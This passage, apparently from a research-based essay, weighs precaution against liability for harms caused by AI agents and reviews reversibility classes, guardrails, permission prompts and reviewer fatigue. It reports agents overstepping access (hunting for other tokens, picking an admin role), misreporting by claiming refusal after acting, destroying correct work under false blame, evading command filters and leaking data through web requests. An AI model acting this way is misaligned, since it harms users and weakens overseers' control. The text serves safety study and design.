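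Wildavsky distrusted expensive precautions against disasters that are merely conceivable. His argument works well for harm B, where the company can delete in stages, but not for harm C, where a single error is too large to recover from. Neither anticipation nor resilience, his two strategies, deals with a disaster that is both hard to predict and impossible to survive, since resilience requires something that can recover.

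### Making companies pay afterwards

A government could also leave precautions to the company and make it pay for any harm it causes. The company would then have a reason to prevent harms that only it can foresee. The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with safety regulation on four considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two favour liability, because companies often know more than regulators about their own activities, and courts have work to do only when harm occurs. The other two favour regulation, because a company may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the harm.

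Suppose the company that runs the fleet has $500 million in assets. It can pay the $1 million for each case of B, so under full liability it expects to pay $100,000 a day and will buy any effective precaution that costs less. If its agents cause C, however, it can lose only its $500 million. C then costs the company an average of $50,000 a day, although the expected harm to everyone is $10 million a day. The company would turn down a precaution against C that cost $1 million a day, even though society would save ten times that amount.

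Liability therefore gives the company a proper incentive to prevent B and almost none to prevent C. Shavell concluded that governments should generally use both methods, because neither is perfect. Compulsory insurance could strengthen the incentive to prevent C, but only up to the limit of the policy.

In practice even B could escape liability. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of experts in December 2025, explains that victims in most countries have to prove that a particular company was negligent. This is very hard when the model's developer, the firm that adapted it and the firm that used it all contributed to the harm. In early 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. The summary suggests that governments consider strict liability for serious incidents, so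 that victims don't have to prove fault. Companies would then be more likely to have to pay, but this wouldn't help with C, because a bankrupt company pays no more under strict liability.

### The dispute over AI

Thirty-six experts from 12 countries met in London during the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law, and disagreed about whether to act before harm or after it. Supporters of precaution argued that anyone deploying an AI system should first identify plausible incidents and plan how to prevent them, because some harms can't be undone and can spread quickly. Opponents replied that such requirements are burdensome and speculative, and that governments find them hard to sustain once people call them overreach.

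The Future Society sides mostly with precaution. It warns in its summary that responding to the most serious incidents after they happen may be inadequate, however quickly they are detected. It recommends that the leading AI companies write down catastrophic scenarios and their plans for preventing them, and obtain independent checks before releasing a system. These recommendations had notable support at the meeting, but not consensus.

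The same summary also proposes using records of real incidents to help governments identify and refine "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that nobody should allow. This makes sense for harms like B, but for C it conflicts with the first-loss claim.

The objection that precautions are speculative has some force, but less when an engineer can trace how the harm would happen. Ahteensuu (2007) distinguishes the claim that the precautionary principle is flawed in itself from the claim that it is wrong for a particular purpose. He concludes that the burden of proof seems to lie with those who reject the principle altogether.

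AEI mainly makes the narrower claim that regulators designed their precautionary rules for older AI systems that analyse large data sets, and that these rules don't suit language models. It prefers case-based regulation, with separate rules for each application instead of one general law. This could help with C, since a health regulator is more likely than a general AI regulator to know what a hospital depends on. But a coding agent can restart a hospital's server without being a medical product, so it may fall outside the health regulator's rules.

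Case-based rules can also be precautionary. The paper's example of the precautionary approach is the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires extensive tests of each new drug before approving it. Regulators who choose rules for each application must therefore still decide whether to introduce them before or after the first harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on aligning the models or restricting access to them. They favour a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

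Resilience can make a harm like C much smaller. If every hospital can work for a day without its network, an agent that takes the network down causes a serious disruption instead of a disaster, and the company can learn from it. But resilience does little to reduce the harm from a leak of confidential records.

This kind of resilience is also a precaution, because it has to exist before the first failure. Hospitals must pay for and test a spare connection while the harm is still hypothetical. The Future Society reports that many organisations have not tested their response plans for AI incidents, while aviation and nuclear operators have to hold regular exercises.

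The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

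## How are precautionary rules for agents written, and what do they cost?

An engineer can write a precaution without knowing how a failure will happen by basing it on a property of the action that is visible beforehand. The most useful property is whether anyone can undo the action. For example, a hosting company's documentation may show that deleting a storage volume is permanent. That is enough to justify a rule that agents must ask before deleting a volume, even if no such loss has happened before. The rule also applies whether the agent misread a request, confused two volumes or followed an attacker's instructions.

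Permanent harm is common enough among reported failures to deserve attention. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% described a loss that nobody could fully reverse. People are more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly, so permanent losses probably make up a much smaller share of all such mistakes.

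### Classes of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file is exactly reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket is compensable, since the agent can cancel it for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues point out that a more capable model can't make its past actions easier to undo. Only changing the tools or the order of work can help, for example by leaving irreversible steps until last.

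Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
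| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act on its own |

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An unclassified tool goes into R4, so the agent can't use it alone until someone has examined it.

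### An email, a backup and a secret

The two schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, because deleting the stored copy doesn't make the recipient forget it. A correction is enough for an email with the wrong meeting time, but not for one with a list of salaries attached. A single label for the email tool will therefore sometimes be wrong, unless the rule also depends on the recipient and the contents.

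Backups can make a deletion look recoverable when it isn't. The PocketOS deletion did not meet the conditions for R1, because the backups were on the same volume as the live data. An engineer classifying deletions has to check whether the backup would survive, which the wording of the command doesn't show.

A leaked secret is worse because, as Zhong and colleagues put it, nobody can make a leaked credential unread. The company can cancel a leaked password, and may avoid any damage if nobody has used it yet, but it can't cancel a patient's medical record.

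Undoing an action can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the decision to a person.

### How POLAR reaches a verdict

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a guardrail that looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Somebody who knows the tools first writes down how they relate to one another. There are five possible relations, shown here with invented examples:

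| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One tool exactly reverses another | Turn a setting on, turn it off | Up to 1 |
| The action is reversible under a condition | Change an order before it ships | Up to 1 if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| One tool makes up for another at a loss | Book a flight, cancel it for a fee | Lower for a larger loss |
| The action uses something up | Spend a single-use voucher | 0 |
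| The effect reaches outside the system | Pay money into an outside account | 0 |

When an agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR searches these relations for a way to reverse each step, starting with the latest. It checks any conditions against a record of the current state. The whole undo sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

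Suppose the agent wants to turn on a setting and book a flight. The setting can be turned off again, so that step scores 1. If the person who wrote the relations gave cancelling the flight a confidence of 0.95 and rated the cancellation fee as a 10% loss, the booking scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The sequence scores 0.855 and passes. If the agent also wanted to pay money into an outside account, the sequence's score would fall to 0. An average would have let the two safe steps partly offset the payment's score of 0.

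The verdict depends on how accurate and complete the relations are. POLAR doesn't test the undo steps or simulate everything the action would change, and Kang and colleagues warn that it may approve a call if someone forgot to record an irreversible effect. But a person can check the list of relations before any agent uses it, and POLAR gives a reason for every refusal.

### What a question costs

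Harm B in the invented fleet, the destruction of a customer's database and its backups, costs an average of $100,000 a day. Asking a person before a risky call could prevent it. If each question costs $1, or about a minute of someone's time, the cost of asking depends almost entirely on how many of the 10 million daily calls trigger a question.

Real classifications can be very broad. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recorded runs of office and customer-service agents. In runs without an attack, it would have triggered requests for confirmation on 1,904 of 8,761 calls (22%). Only about 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Suppose also that B can arise only from calls that delete data, and that these make up 1 call in 10,000.

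| When the agent asks | Questions a day | Cost a day | Share of B that people must catch to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 10 million | $10 million | Impossible |
| Before 22% of calls | 2.2 million | $2.2 million | Impossible |
| Before 0.8% of calls | 80,000 | $80,000 | 80% |
| Before calls that delete data | 1,000 | $1,000 | 1% |

Asking before every call would cost 100 times as much as the harm it prevents, while asking only before deletions would cost a hundredth as much as the harm it prevents. The company could adopt the second rule before losing any databases and without an accurate base rate. A lost database costs a million times as much as a question, so if the check catches every disastrous deletion, the rule is worthwhile when more than one deletion in a million would be disastrous. In the fleet, about one in 10,000 would be.

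People often approve dangerous commands when asked to check an agent's work. In a study reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic sells, blocked 89% of such commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with a database to lose.

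At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking before deletions would save $13,600 a day at a cost of $1,000, while asking before 0.8% of calls would save the same amount at a cost of $80,000. The deletion rule still saves more than it costs, but it leaves $86,400 of the expected daily loss in place.

Permission prompts themselves could be better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people don't necessarily understand a request they see on the screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A prompt that said "This also deletes the backups" would probably have stopped more people than one that gave the name of a volume.

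### Rules that don't depend on a good answer

Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. This works only if they notice before the time runs out and the delay covers every way of deleting the data. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and undo what each command did. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Holding back changes doesn't stop an agent from reading secrets, so YoloFS also requires permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

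A cap on scope limits how much an agent can delete, spend or change at once. It works if the harm grows with the quantity capped and the agent can't get around the cap by splitting a large action into many small ones. In one set of simulated tasks, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused. The transfer failed because the account didn't hold enough money, so the low balance happened to act as a cap.

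Giving an agent its own credentials, with access only to what it needs, makes some harms impossible whatever the agent tries to do. This works only if someone knows what each credential permits and the agent can't find another. Anthropic describes one agent that began searching settings files for other access tokens after a login error, and another that chose a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing. A classifier blocked the request for the administrative role.

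A staged rollout works only if harm shows up quickly and the company can bear the loss in the first group. It would have helped with CrowdStrike's faulty update but done little for UniSuper, whose private cloud ran normally for a year before the system deleted it.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

The simplest arrangement would be to let agents decide for themselves when to stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one version of the task, while the other differs in a single detail that gives it a reason to stop, such as a missing instruction or two contradictory records. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

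The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that called for a change, compared with 61.8% of those that called only for a report.

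Some models stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had refused. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason. Current models are newer than those tested and may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks did little to predict restraint.

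A gate outside the model can stop an action even when the model's judgement fails. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested such a gate on falsely accused agents. Each agent starts with correct work, which someone then blames for a later problem. The agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, an agent accused of causing a certificate error removed the certificate's link to a website, although it had recognised that this would take down the site's secure connection.

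The gate withheld any rollback, deletion or reversal of verified work until the agent cited new evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. Mao and colleagues compared it with a written rule that asked for the same kind of evidence, and with a version of the gate that switched on only when the agent seemed to be accepting the blame or ignoring evidence. The results combine two models, each run in four different agent programs:

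| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work | Runs in which it accepted false blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 39.39% |
| Written evidence rule | 13.15% | 17.26% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 23.11% |
| Gate that switches on at warning signs | 10.82% | 18.53% |

The gate prevented most of the damage but left many false confessions. That is a reasonable result for a safeguard against irreversible harm, since a user can correct a mistaken apology. The written evidence rule did almost as well, which is more surprising because repeating a prohibition had helped only modestly in the simulations of the SaaStr deletion. The evidence rule may have worked better because it gave the agent something definite to look for.

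Every accusation in this test was false, so a gate that blocked all corrections would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how often the gate would stop an agent from correcting work that was faulty.

### False blocks and tired reviewers

Anthropic's classifier shows how a designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that agents had taken in real sessions. Adding a slower second stage to review the flagged calls reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The sample contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the miss rates are rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

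In the invented fleet, the strict first stage alone would cause 850,000 false blocks a day, and both stages together would cause 40,000. The company could use the strict stage only for the 1,000 daily deletions, where a false-block rate of 8.5% would mean 85 false blocks a day. The rate might well be higher for deletions than for ordinary calls, but even if the strict stage blocked every deletion, the disruption would be small compared with harm B.

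A false block does little harm if the agent can do the job another way, but much more if the forbidden action is the job itself. In simulated shops, POLAR often stopped agents from processing returns because a return has effects outside the system, even when the customer had asked for one. The average score of one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, POLAR raised the average score in only eight of 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models working for an airline.

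Even the airline result may have little to do with reversibility. With one model, Kang and colleagues removed so many relations that POLAR refused nearly every call that would change anything. This version raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

Approval fatigue builds up more slowly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think habit is a likelier explanation than improvement in the agents, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The agents may still have improved,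 which would justify some of the extra approvals.

Asking more questions can even make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guardrail sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among dozens of dull ones. These results depend on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. Nobody has measured that curve for people who review agents' actions, but the drop among Anthropic's testers points the same way.

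Anthropic found that experienced users let its coding agent run without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but also interrupted it more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise work that takes several minutes, but it can't stop a deletion that takes one request.

### Wrong labels and harmless steps

A rule about irreversible actions fails if the guardrail doesn't detect them. Many guardrails check for dangerous commands by name. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent barred from the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. They found 52 reports in which such a filter had failed because it checked the text of a command rather than its effect.

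Many tools come with hints about whether they only read data or can destroy it, but these hints are also unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their five classes and compared them with their own draft labels. The two disagreed for 118 tools, and for 20 of these the hints would have let an agent act without asking when the draft labels required it to ask. The draft labels aren't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, only 75 kept the same class.

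Even if a guardrail correctly labels each action as reversible or irreversible, it can miss an irreversible harm caused by several reversible actions. Suppose a company has a database and one backup. The company can restore either one from the other, but if an agent deletes both, the data is gone. A guardrail that labeled the deletions in advance would allow both. To prevent the loss, it has to check again after the first deletion whether another copy still exists.

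Leaks can happen in the same way. Reading a customer's file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent can leak the file's contents by putting them in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a guard that tracks whether the agent has read any data and, if it has, requires confirmation before any later action that could send information to an unapproved destination. In recorded runs, they could link 29 successful attacks to specific actions. A simpler rule that required confirmation before every change would have flagged 18 of those actions, and the guard would have flagged all 29. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard added only nine confirmation requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All of the improvement came from treating web requests as possible leaks, so it may not carry over to other kinds of sequence.

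### Adjusting a rule and removing it

Incidents can still improve rules like these by revealing a property that nobody had thought to check. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The lesson is about targets the agent has guessed, so it applies to databases as well as jobs.

False blocks can show where a rule is too broad. If half of the fleet's 1,000 daily deletions affect only temporary files, exempting them halves how often the agents must ask. Waghmare and Sufi advise that an exception should describe a specific safe form of the action, not just the absence of an alarming word. For instance, a database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. AutoSpec adds exceptions to fit labelled examples, so it would need a similar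 check before anyone relied on it for rare harms.

Tests can correct a label without an incident. Waghmare and Sufi had classed saving a change in git as R1, because git has a documented way to undo it. When they tried this while merging two versions, undoing the save restored the files but not git's record of the unfinished merge.

A period without incidents is a poor reason to remove a rule. Suppose the agents propose 90,000 deletions over 90 days, and none of them would have destroyed a customer's database. By the rule of three, the rate of disastrous deletions could still be as high as 1 in 30,000. That is about 33 times the one-in-a-million rate below which a $1 question with a perfect check stops paying for itself. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need three million deletions without a disastrous one, which would take more than eight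 years at the same pace.

A much better reason to remove the rule is that the property that justified it has changed. If the hosting company starts keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours, and an engineer confirms by testing that customers can restore them, asking before every deletion may no longer be worth a dollar. This holds even if the company lost a database the month before.
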